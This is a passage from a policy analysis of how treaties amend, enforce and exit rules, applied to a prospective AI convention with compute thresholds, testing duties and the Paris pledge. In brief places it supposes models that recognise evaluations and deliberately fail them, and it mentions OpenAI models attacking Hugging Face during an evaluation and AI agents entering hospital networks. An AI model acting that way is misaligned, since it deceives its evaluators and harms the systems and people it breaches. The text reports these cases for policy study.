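Without an objection, the process should take about a year, but the only changes so far took longer. After the poisoning in Salisbury, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed on 16 October 2018 to add two families of nerve agents known as Novichoks, and Russia made a rival proposal. The Council backed the Western proposal in January 2019, Russia objected, and both proposals went to the conference. After Russia revised its text, the conference approved both by consensus on 27 November 2019. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal.

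Russia's objection delayed the change but did not defeat it, and Russia became bound by the same duties as the governments that had accused it of using the poison. The conference could have outvoted Russia, which probably made a compromise easier to reach.

### The five procedures compared

| Procedure | Who proposes | Who decides | Whom it binds | Way out | Time from adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
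| Ordinary amendment | Any party | Two thirds of parties voting, then each party by ratifying | Parties that ratify | Do not ratify | 26 months (Kigali Amendment, 2016–2019) |
| Adjustment | Any party | Two thirds of parties voting, with majorities in both groups | All parties | Leave the protocol | 7 months (Quito, 2018–2019) |
| Tacit acceptance | Any party | Two thirds of parties voting, unless enough object later | All except objectors | Object, or delay for a year | 25 months (SOLAS, 2004–2006) |
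| Notified differences | Governments and ICAO bodies | Two thirds of the Council, unless most parties disapprove | All, except where they notify a difference | Notify a difference | 6 months (airline emissions, 2018–2019) |
| Change to a list | Any party | Council and silent approval, or the conference | All parties | Leave the convention | 6 months (nerve agents, 2019–2020) |

All these times leave out the work before adoption. Governments first proposed limiting HFCs under the Montreal Protocol in 2009, seven years before they met in Kigali. Even an uncontroversial ozone adjustment or SOLAS amendment needs six months' notice before adoption, so the Quito adjustments took at least 13 months in total.

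### What the delay does to a compute threshold

Suppose an AI convention covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP because, when governments draft it, a model needs that much computation to acquire some dangerous capability. Developers then find better training methods. If the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years a developer needs only

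10²⁵ / *r*ᵗ FLOP.

A developer that uses at least this amount but stays below 10²⁵ gets the dangerous capability without having any duty under the convention. After 30 months, it would need about 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP if *r* is 3, or 1.1 × 10²³ if *r* is 6, so the threshold would be 16 or 88 times too high.

#### How fast training methods improve

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, which makes *r* about 2.8. Their 95 per cent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to an *r* between 1.8 and 5.3. A later Epoch AI study with researchers at Google DeepMind, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), used scores on many tests and found somewhat faster progress.

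Other researchers disagree about what such averages mean. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 appear only in large models. In small models, the team could account for less than a hundredfold improvement over those eleven years, which makes *r* about 1.5 at most. Aaron Scher of MIRI suggested in a rough December 2025 analysis that *r* might be as high as 60 for developers catching up with recent models.

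These estimates measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. A treaty addresses particular dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers, and these may not improve at the same rate as text prediction. The values 3 and 6 are illustrative, and the true rate could easily lie outside that range.

#### The calculation for each procedure

Assuming the parties choose the right threshold on the day they adopt it, the table shows how much computation would be needed to reach the same capability on the day the rule takes effect.

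| Procedure | Delay in days | If *r* = 3 | If *r* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified differences | 188 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Change to a list | 193 | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Adjustment | 224 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Tacit acceptance | 772 | 9.8 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10²³ |
| Ordinary amendment | 808 | 8.8 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ |

With the three faster procedures, the new threshold would be roughly two or three times too high when it took effect. With tacit acceptance or an ordinary amendment, it would be 10 to 53 times too high. The nerve agent case took 600 days if counted from the first proposal. After that long, the computation needed would be 1.6 × 10²⁴ or 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a single objection can remove most of the advantage of a fast procedure.

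Negotiators could allow for the delay by adopting a lower number from the start, but they would have to guess *r*. The right numbers for the two values of *r* differ by a factor of more than four under tacit acceptance but only 1.4 under the aviation procedure, so a wrong guess about technical progress does much less harm when the procedure is faster.

A long delay could also allow dangerous training by people whom inspectors are not watching. The MIRI draft would allow 16 H100 chips outside declared facilities. At half their top speed, these chips would take about 15 months to perform 6.4 × 10²³ operations, but less than three months to perform 1.1 × 10²³. If *r* were 6, the smaller number of operations would be enough, after 30 months, for a group with these chips to reach a capability that had once needed 10²⁵ FLOP. Gundlach's findings are some reason to doubt this, since methods that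 work well in a large data centre may help a small cluster much less.

#### A threshold that falls automatically

A convention could instead schedule reductions in the threshold, for example by dividing it by three each year. After two years it would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If *r* turned out to be 6, the dangerous capability would need only 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold would be four times too high, whereas a fixed threshold would be 36 times too high. If *r* were 2, the rule would cover some models less capable than those the negotiators had intended to cover. The parties could use a fast procedure to correct either error.

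The parties could also agree on a formula and have a technical body publish the number, much as ICAO's dangerous goods annex relies on instructions that the Council can change. This would come closest to the frequent revisions some researchers want. Scholefield and colleagues cite Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who propose that the parties review the threshold in Geneva at least once a year, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who argue for revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. None of the five procedures in the table could work that quickly. Domestic laws leave such revisions to officials. The EU's AI Act, for instance, gives the task to the European Commission's AI Office.

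### Compute thresholds, capability thresholds and review dates

A capability threshold does not become outdated in the way a compute threshold does. If a treaty covers any model that can break into a hospital network without human help, the amount of computation used to train the model does not matter. However, officials can apply this rule only after the model exists, while they can apply a compute threshold before training begins, because a developer has to plan its chips and electricity in advance.

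Capability is also difficult to test. Scholefield and colleagues note that a small change in how testers word a question can significantly alter a model's score. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot answer questions about biology is probably unable to help someone make a biological weapon, but that a model that answers them well is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a controlled trial in which untrained people attempt the relevant tasks with and without the model. Such trials could persuade a sceptical government, but they would probably take months, so a treaty would need a rule on whether the developer could release the model in the meantime.

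Other measures also have problems. The number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, roughly tracks computation but is harder to monitor, and there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data. Experts also disagree about which computation should count. A rule that covers only initial training would miss models that developers greatly improve afterwards, or that perform better when they use more computation to answer each question. Changing the definition of training compute could therefore affect developers as much as changing the threshold.

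Compute and capability thresholds work better together than separately. A fairly low compute threshold could trigger testing, and the test results could determine whether stricter duties applied. Negotiators would have good reason to set the compute threshold low. If it was too high, dangerous models would go untested, whereas a threshold that was a little too low would put some harmless models through unnecessary tests, which is a much smaller burden than a mistaken ban.

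Review dates oblige governments to reconsider a rule even when none of them has proposed a change. The Montreal Protocol's four-year interval would be of little use for AI. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall 81-fold over four years, and if it fell by a factor of six each year, it would fall nearly 1,300-fold. Annual reviews would limit the fall between reviews to a factor of three or six.

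A review date cannot make governments agree, and the effect of a deadlock depends on what the treaty provides for when they don't. If a fixed threshold stays in place, it becomes less effective every month, and a government that wants weaker rules only has to block a decision. If the threshold falls automatically, a deadlock makes the rules stricter, so the governments with large AI industries have to persuade the others to act. If the rule expires, no government is bound by it. In a body that works by consensus, this choice of default could have more effect than the original threshold.

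### Which AI duties belong in a fast annex

Existing treaties exclude some provisions from their fast amendment procedures. SOLAS uses tacit acceptance for most of its technical annex but requires express acceptance by two thirds of the parties for changes to its articles and to the chapter on surveys and certificates. The Montreal Protocol lets the parties adjust limits on listed chemicals but requires an amendment to add new chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the simplified procedure for every change to its chemical lists but expressly excludes the rules on challenge inspections from it.

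Reporting forms and lists of emergency contacts are the easiest AI rules to put in an annex. A secretariat could probably update them without a vote. Lists of required tests could follow the procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention, with a technical body checking each proposal before governments can object. If researchers found a dangerous new capability in AI models, the parties could add a test for it within about a year. They might want a faster procedure for temporary additions.

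Bans, inspection rights and new kinds of duty, such as a fee on training or an obligation to share models, need full consent. A right to enter data centres can expose company secrets and military work, and legislatures would want to vote on it. If a government has accepted inspections only of civilian data centres, a majority of other states should not be able to extend them to its defence ministry.

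Compute thresholds are harder to classify because the effect of changing one depends on the duty it triggers. Lowering a reporting threshold adds some paperwork for developers, but lowering the upper threshold in the MIRI draft would extend a ban to smaller training runs. Scher and colleagues want the thresholds to remain adjustable after the agreement takes effect, and rightly argue that the agreement will be more responsive if fewer parties have to approve changes. However, the United States and China, as the first members of the draft's council, could then decide what a laboratory in India was allowed to train.

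One compromise would be to limit how much the parties could change the number through the fast procedure. For example, they could lower a reporting threshold by a factor of up to ten each year, but could not take it below 10²³ FLOP without a full amendment. That would be fast enough to keep up if *r* were 6, at least for the first two and a half years, and a legislature would know the strictest rule that could result from its vote.

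#### A dispute over shipping emissions

In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would limit greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and put a price on them. They planned to add it to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, which also uses tacit acceptance. The shipping association BIMCO (2025) reports that several governments thought an economic measure went beyond the treaty's scope, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could include one.

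When governments met in October 2025 to adopt the framework, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed explicit acceptance, which would have required governments to actively approve the framework before it could take effect (Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*). BIMCO reports that many states supported the idea while others insisted on the usual procedure. Governments voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year (DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*). China and India voted to postpone, and Greece and Cyprus, which had supported the framework in April, abstained (CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC Meeting Fails to Adopt Net Zero Framework*).

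The tonnage rule also discouraged supporters from forcing a vote on adoption. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* points out that states with more than half of registered tonnage could have overturned a narrow win by objecting in writing afterwards.

In February 2026 an American official warned that the future of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) was at risk if it took decisions without explicit acceptance (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO*, 2026). On 4 December governments postponed adoption of the IMO Net-Zero Framework a second time, although most supported its core design (World Resources Institute, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). Observers now expect the rules to take effect in 2029 instead of 2027 (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major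 Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, 2026).

The United States opposed the emissions price itself, so a different procedure would not have ended the argument. But opponents could also attack the procedure, and some governments that might have accepted the price could still object to how it was introduced. If the parties to an AI convention tried to introduce a tax on computing power through an annex meant for test lists, they could expect a similar fight, and might find it harder to update the test lists afterwards.

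### Consent and uniformity

The main objection to fast procedures is that they bind states to rules they never approved. Defenders reply that a government consents to the procedure when it ratifies the treaty. This argument is legally sound, but a parliament that approved a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 may not have expected it to be lowered to 10²³ in 2030, and a national court might hesitate to enforce the new threshold.

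Tacit acceptance also allows a government to accept a rule without noticing it. A small ministry may have nobody who can assess a change to an AI test within a year. The older procedure was no better at measuring agreement, since it counted silence as refusal. A secretariat could help by explaining each change in plain language and reminding governments before the deadline.

#### Opt-outs

A right to object or to notify a difference directly protects a state's consent, but using it leaves the parties with different duties. If India objected to a lower threshold and Pakistan did not, Pakistan would have to regulate models that Indian developers could train freely. Pakistan might well object too, for fear of falling behind, even if it thought the new threshold was sensible.

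The harm from an opt-out depends on which state uses it. Little would change if 50 countries without frontier developers rejected a new testing rule, but if the United States rejected it, most of the leading developers would be exempt. A smaller country could also use an opt-out to attract developers that wanted to avoid the tests, as some countries have attracted shipowners with low taxes and light regulation.

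An AI convention could adapt the SOLAS rule on certificates as a partial remedy. It could require parties to accept each other's safety test results, but let them refuse results from a state that had objected to the current test list. Developers in that state would have to repeat the tests in each country where they wanted to sell models. This would put some pressure on the objecting government without forcing it to accept the list, though it would not affect a military laboratory with no foreign customers.

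#### Voting rules

A treaty can also protect consent by requiring broad support for changes. The Montreal Protocol's double majority prevents rich and poor countries from outvoting each other. An AI convention could require majorities both among the states that host frontier developers and among the rest. The first group would be very small, so one or two governments could often block a change.

A version of the SOLAS tonnage rule based on computing power would concentrate the power to block amendments even further. Under SOLAS, objectors need allies because no single country has half of the world's merchant fleet, although Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together come close. Computing power is distributed much less evenly. The United States has about three quarters of it by Epoch AI's estimate, so it could block an amendment alone if the threshold were half. With a threshold of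 80 per cent, it would need at least one ally, but it might then refuse to join the convention.

The strictest voting rule is also largely untested, because the parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted their adjustments by consensus. Nobody knows how a major power would react if others outvoted it on something it cared about. It could leave after a year's notice. A government that expected to lose such votes might never ratify, and then neither the old threshold nor the new one would apply to its developers.

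## How precise and how lasting a treaty duty can be

Supporters of a binding AI treaty often argue that it would give governments and developers more certainty than a voluntary pledge. Certainty can mean that the duties would be clear, that national courts would enforce them, or that they would last. A treaty may offer one of these without the others. For instance, tacit acceptance can keep a rule up to date but make it harder to enforce in a country whose legislature never voted on the change.

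A convention might require each party to make its developers "evaluate frontier models before deployment". Governments could probably agree on this wording quickly because it does not specify which models are frontier models, what counts as an evaluation, or whether a company that gives a model only to its own staff has deployed it.

### Exact rules and general standards

Negotiators could make the duty exact by requiring a developer to run 40 tests, listed in an annex, for dangerous abilities before giving the public access to a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer could not release a model that passed more than five of them. If the results were genuine, Pakistan could check an Indian developer's compliance without relying on anyone's judgment.

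The rule would work less well as AI changed, partly because the compute threshold would go out of date. A developer could also train a model to fail those 40 tests while leaving similar abilities intact. A model that recognised the tests might fail them without the developer intending it. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, also warns about this problem. A new danger not on the list would go untested. In all these cases the developer could show that it had followed the annex, and other parties would find it hard to prove a breach.

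Car regulators have had the same problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The exact limit had not prevented this, but American law also had a general ban on devices that defeat emissions controls, which gave regulators a clear case. An AI treaty could similarly add a ban on training models to evade its tests.

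A treaty could instead set a general standard, such as a duty to evaluate models "by the best available methods, in proportion to the risk". This wording would not go out of date. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that the standard of care required of states in seabed mining can become stricter as scientific knowledge improves. A duty to test AI models could become stricter in the same way.

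It is hard to know what a general standard requires before a dispute arises. In 2010 the ICJ held that a state must assess an industrial project that might cause significant environmental harm across a border, but that general international law does not specify what the assessment must contain, so each state decides for itself. In 2015 the Court found that Costa Rica had breached this duty by building a road along its border with Nicaragua without an assessment. Under a similar duty to evaluate AI models, a government would probably be found in breach if its developers ran no tests, but might well not be if they ran poor ones.

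Even a single government can struggle to apply an undefined standard. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, notes that officials had no defined criteria for judging whether a model was safe to release, and that OpenAI expected them to approve customers one by one. Hashim still thought it better for the government to act than to do nothing. OpenAI could at least negotiate with officials in its own country, but if India allowed two days for testing an Indian model and Pakistan thought it needed two months, the two states would have no agreed way to decide who was right.

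In 1992 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that exact rules take more effort to write and general standards take more effort to apply, so an exact rule is worth writing when officials will apply it often. Developers release relatively few frontier models, and these differ a lot, which favours a general standard. But Kaplow was writing about legal systems in which somebody has the authority to interpret a standard, and states that distrust each other would first have to agree on who should have that authority.

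Duties about procedure can stay exact for longer. A treaty could require developers to publish their test methods and results at least 14 days before a release, whatever the current tests are. This would not guarantee good tests, but other governments could see the bad ones. (None of these rules would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models carried it out during an evaluation.)

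### What national courts will enforce

A clear treaty duty may still have no effect in a national court. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. A state can therefore violate international law while its judges have no power to correct the breach.

#### The methyl bromide case

Methyl bromide is a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. In 2004 the parties decided that American users could have about 8,900 tonnes in 2005, of which about 7,700 could be newly produced or imported. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a rule on these exemptions. JURIST's *Federal appeals court upholds EPA pesticide rule despite treaty* (2006)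 reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a campaign group, sued because it believed the EPA had allowed too much new production.

The case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The judges first ruled that NRDC had no right to sue. According to the opinion reproduced in vLex's *Natural Res. Def. Council v. Environ. Prot. Agency*, they changed their minds after both sides supplied new information, and then decided whether the EPA had broken the law.

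In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (29 August 2006), the D.C. Circuit ruled against NRDC in an opinion by Judge Randolph. NRDC had argued that the EPA's rule was "not in accordance with law", the test in the Clean Air Act, because it violated decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol. The court held that decisions made after the United States ratified the protocol were side agreements, not law in this sense. It also thought NRDC's reading raised serious constitutional problems. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) explains that, under this reading, an international body would be making federal law, although the Constitution gives that power to Congress and has its own procedure for treaties.

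The ruling is narrow. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited" (Edwards, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*). The court did not prevent other governments from raising American compliance at the protocol's meetings. Congress had also defined the protocol in the Clean Air Act to include adjustments, the binding changes that parties make by vote. A legislature can therefore agree in advance to give later changes domestic effect.

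If an AI convention let its conference choose the tests, Congress would probably have to do something similar. Otherwise, an American group that wanted the government to apply a new test could expect the same ruling as NRDC. The Supreme Court similarly held in 2008 that an ICJ judgment in favour of Mexican prisoners did not automatically bind American courts, even though the United States had an international duty to comply. Texas executed one of the prisoners that August.

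#### Dutch courts and the tobacco convention

Dutch courts can go much further. Under the constitution, treaty provisions and decisions of international organisations can bind people directly once the government has published them, if their content is suitable. They then prevail over conflicting Dutch laws. In 2014 the supreme court struck down a smoking exemption for small cafés because it conflicted with the tobacco convention. In 2019 it ruled against separate smoking rooms in bars, and drew on guidelines that the convention's conference had adopted after the Netherlands joined.

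The smoking cases succeeded partly because the tobacco convention requires a definite result, protection from smoke in indoor public places. A Dutch judge might decide that a duty to "evaluate frontier models" is too vague to apply without further legislation. A judge would be more likely to apply a duty that listed the exact tests.

### How legislatures approve a treaty

The United States can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present support it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on the rights of disabled people, five votes short, even though the convention was largely modelled on American law. When the Senate does consent to a treaty, it often attaches conditions, and the president then decides whether to ratify. A common condition declares that courts cannot apply the treaty until Congress passes a law to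 implement it. An AI treaty with this condition would need a second vote in the Senate and one in the House of Representatives before courts could apply it.

Presidents can sometimes join an agreement without a Senate vote by relying on powers they already have. According to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026), Presidents Obama and Biden used the Senate's unanimous approval of the 1992 climate convention to justify joining the Paris Agreement without another vote. A president might try this with an AI protocol if the Senate had approved the framework convention. This would be harder if the protocol placed new duties on private developers, because the president would need a law to enforce those duties.

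The Dutch parliament can approve a treaty without voting. The government submits the text to both chambers, and the treaty is approved if neither chamber, nor a fifth of the members of either one, asks for a formal vote within 30 days. Later changes to a treaty's technical annexes usually need no new approval unless parliament has reserved the right to give it. This simplifies regular updates, but members could easily overlook an important one.

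### How a state can leave

Most modern treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention presumes that parties cannot withdraw, unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights, which has no such clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if all the other parties agreed, and the UN still lists North Korea as a party.

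| Treaty | When a party can give notice | Length of notice | Must it give a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Any time | 3 months | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any time | 90 days | Yes |
| Council of Europe AI convention, once in force | Any time | 3 months, then until the first day of the next month | No |
| UN cybercrime convention, once in force | Any time | 1 year | No |
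| UN climate convention | 3 years after joining | 1 year | No |

#### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The party must explain these events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but nobody has to accept the explanation.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after the IAEA asked to inspect suspected waste sites. It suspended its withdrawal that June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it announced it was leaving and claimed it needed to wait only one more day. Many governments thought a new three-month period had begun. The parties never formally settled whether or when North Korea had left, and the Security Council took no action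 over the withdrawal.

After leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea remained responsible for breaches it had already committed, but it kept the plutonium and expertise it had acquired as a party. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged governments to sell nuclear equipment only on condition that they could demand it back if the buyer left the treaty. An AI convention could set the same condition for chip sales, although nobody can take back a trained model or the knowledge of how to build one.

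More than three years passed between North Korea's second announcement that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its first nuclear test, in October 2006. A government with a large data centre could train a new AI model much faster. The initial training of DeepSeek-V3 took less than two months in 2024, so a state that gave three months' notice might have a new model soon after its duties ended. It could begin training during the notice period if inspectors had already left. A longer notice period would help only if inspections continued until the last day.

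A treaty that is hard to leave may attract fewer parties. In 2005 the legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued that governments will accept deeper commitments if they can leave when circumstances change. This seems especially relevant to AI, because governments cannot predict how important the technology will become. One compromise would be to delay withdrawal only in dangerous circumstances. Under the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, for example, a state that is at war when its notice period expires remains bound until the war ends.

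#### The United States and the climate convention

President Trump decided in January 2026 to leave the UN climate convention, but the United States was still a party at the end of that year. OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027* reports that the UN confirmed receiving the formal notice and that the exit will take effect on 27 February 2027. On 17 November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) still described the exit as due in 2027.

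The United States had already left the Paris Agreement, which also requires a year's notice. That withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026).

During the notice period, the United States still has all its duties under the convention, including reporting its emissions. But OKDIARIO reports that the country had already stopped funding the convention, submitted no emissions data in 2025, and sent no delegates to that year's climate conference. Under an AI treaty, a government could likewise stop reporting incidents long before it formally left.

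Only parties to the UN climate convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to rejoin the agreement would first have to bring the United States back into the convention. Jean Galbraith, a law professor, has argued that a president can rejoin a treaty on the basis of the Senate's original vote, but no court has settled the question.

American presidents need the Senate's consent to join a treaty like the climate convention, but they have usually withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, without ruling on who had the power to end it. In 2023 Congress tried to restrict presidents' power to withdraw by barring them from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. It could attempt something similar for an AI treaty.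 The Dutch constitution requires parliament to approve withdrawals as well as new treaties.

### Leaving the details to voluntary standards

Lawyers often suggest combining a stable treaty with technical standards that another body keeps current. The treaty gives the standards legal weight by referring to them, which is called incorporation by reference. If it refers to a particular edition, governments know exactly what they are accepting, but that edition will become outdated. Referring to whatever edition is current avoids this problem, but governments then accept rules that nobody has written yet.

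#### Food safety

The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, in force since 1995, refers to the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission rather than setting its own limits on particular pesticides or additives. The commission is a UN body with more than 180 members. Its standards are voluntary, but a government whose rules conform to them is presumed to be meeting its obligations under the WTO agreement. A government that wants stricter protection must justify it scientifically. The agreement also covers standards that the commission adopts later, so governments have not had to amend the treaty for each new pesticide.

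The reference also made the standards more controversial. In 1995 the commission adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions, over European opposition. The United States and Canada then challenged the European ban on hormone-treated beef at the WTO. The appeal judges held in 1998 that Europe could demand more protection than the standards provided, but that it had not supported its ban with an adequate risk assessment. Europe kept the ban, and the WTO allowed the United States to impose extra tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. In 2012 the commission approved limits for another livestock drug by 69 votes to 67.

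An AI convention could use a similar clause. It would keep the general duty to evaluate frontier models before deployment, and presume that a party complied if its developers used the current methods of a named international body. A party could use other tests if it showed that they were at least as good. India and Pakistan could then judge each other's tests against the body's methods, and a party that ignored those methods would have to explain why.

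This would probably make the chosen body's meetings more political. Governments and developers that had treated its documents as technical advice would have a strong reason to fight over the wording. American lawyers might also revive the objection from the methyl bromide case if the clause gave future methods direct legal force.

#### The network of AI institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is the most obvious candidate to write the methods. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AISI, lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Governments set up the network in 2024, and it completed its first guidance on best practice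 in July 2026.

The network took about two years to do this, no faster than some treaty procedures for changing technical rules. Future editions may take less time, since the members now have a text to revise. The members also discussed unsolved problems in evaluating AI agents, so they may not yet have reliable methods for doing so.

Membership is a more serious problem. China, India and Russia do not belong to the network, and one of its members, the United States, opposes global AI rules. China would have little reason to accept a treaty that let a ten-member network it does not belong to decide what counted as a proper test. The network could admit China, but some members might then be less willing to discuss how they test for dangerous abilities.

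#### The UN cyber norms

Some voluntary standards have no treaty behind them. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure and should respond when a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack asks for help. The UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms.

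That December, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Ukraine could point out that Russia had helped to write the norms, but they gave Ukraine no legal claim. To bring one, it would have had to rely on general international law and find a court with jurisdiction over Russia.

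The norms have still been useful. They gave governments a shared vocabulary for condemning attacks. The same UN process also led to a directory of emergency contacts, which opened in 2024. More than 100 states have named contacts without having to ratify anything. A directory for AI incidents could start the same way, before governments agree on a binding duty to send warnings.

### The Paris pledge

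The Paris pledge of 9 November 2026 is a voluntary text on frontier AI that governments and companies signed together. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. Its three parts cover evaluation, responsibility and early warning, and the wording is much firmer on some subjects than on others.

| Subject | What the signatories promised | What the text leaves open |
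|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Which tests, and whether they come before release |
| Publishing results | Signatories will publish "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format | Who decides what is sensitive |
| Shutdown | Developers will have ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use | When they must use them |
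| Incident warnings | Signatories commit to sharing information, and "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements | What counts as a serious incident, whom to warn and how soon |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels | When the channels will open |

The shutdown promise is unusually broad because it covers models that a developer has not released, which the Council of Europe's AI convention largely does not regulate. The testing pledge is weaker than the September call from Finland and Norway for mandatory tests before release. The Paris signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which includes testing before release only where a national authority requires it.

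The signatories' pledge on incidents is only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government that learned of an attack on another country's hospitals could therefore keep quiet for a month without clearly breaking the pledge.

It is even slightly unclear who signed what. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. The Dutch government's page, published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The Canadian page states that the text remained open to new signatories, which explains the extra states but not the missing company. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the French president's office, include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version omits it. A treaty's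 depositary would keep one official text and one list of parties.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the pledge sets no shared limits on risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

### Speed without a legal claim

The pledge's main advantage is speed, because the signatories could start carrying it out the same day, without a parliamentary vote or a minimum number of ratifications. It also includes companies directly, which a treaty normally does not. If the promises prove too vague, the signatories can write more precise ones at their next meeting.

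Voluntary standards can change what governments do. In 1988 a committee of central banks and regulators from a small group of rich countries published common rules on how much capital banks should hold. The rules had no legal force, but more than 100 countries adopted them in some form. Regulators wrote them into national law so they could enforce them against their own banks. Governments could do the same with tests for AI models. An exact test would be easier to copy into law than a promise to test "where appropriate".

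A company's promise may also have some legal force under domestic law. The US Federal Trade Commission has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive practices, and it could make the same argument if an American developer publicly promised to test its models and did not. But it would have to show that the developer broke a definite promise to consumers, and the qualifications in the Paris text would make that difficult.

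Other governments have fewer options when a signatory breaks the pledge. If a signatory learned that one of its developers' AI agents had entered a Japanese hospital network, and the signatory told nobody, Japan could protest, publish what it knew or pass stricter laws of its own. It could not claim compensation under the pledge or take the other government to a court or treaty body for breaking it. A signatory can also abandon the pledge without notice. By contrast, the WTO's food safety rules gave the United States a ruling against Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef and the right to impose tariffs in response, although they did not end the ban.

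The lack of a legal claim matters less between friendly states. If France ignored a warning from Canada about a French model, Canadian ministers could raise it at their next meeting with French ministers, and France would have other reasons to keep Canada's goodwill. India has much less to bargain with if Pakistan breaks a promise, so a legal claim is more useful to India, even if it takes years to pursue. But the two governments may accept only a voluntary text at first, and a shared list of test methods and emergency contacts would still help both.
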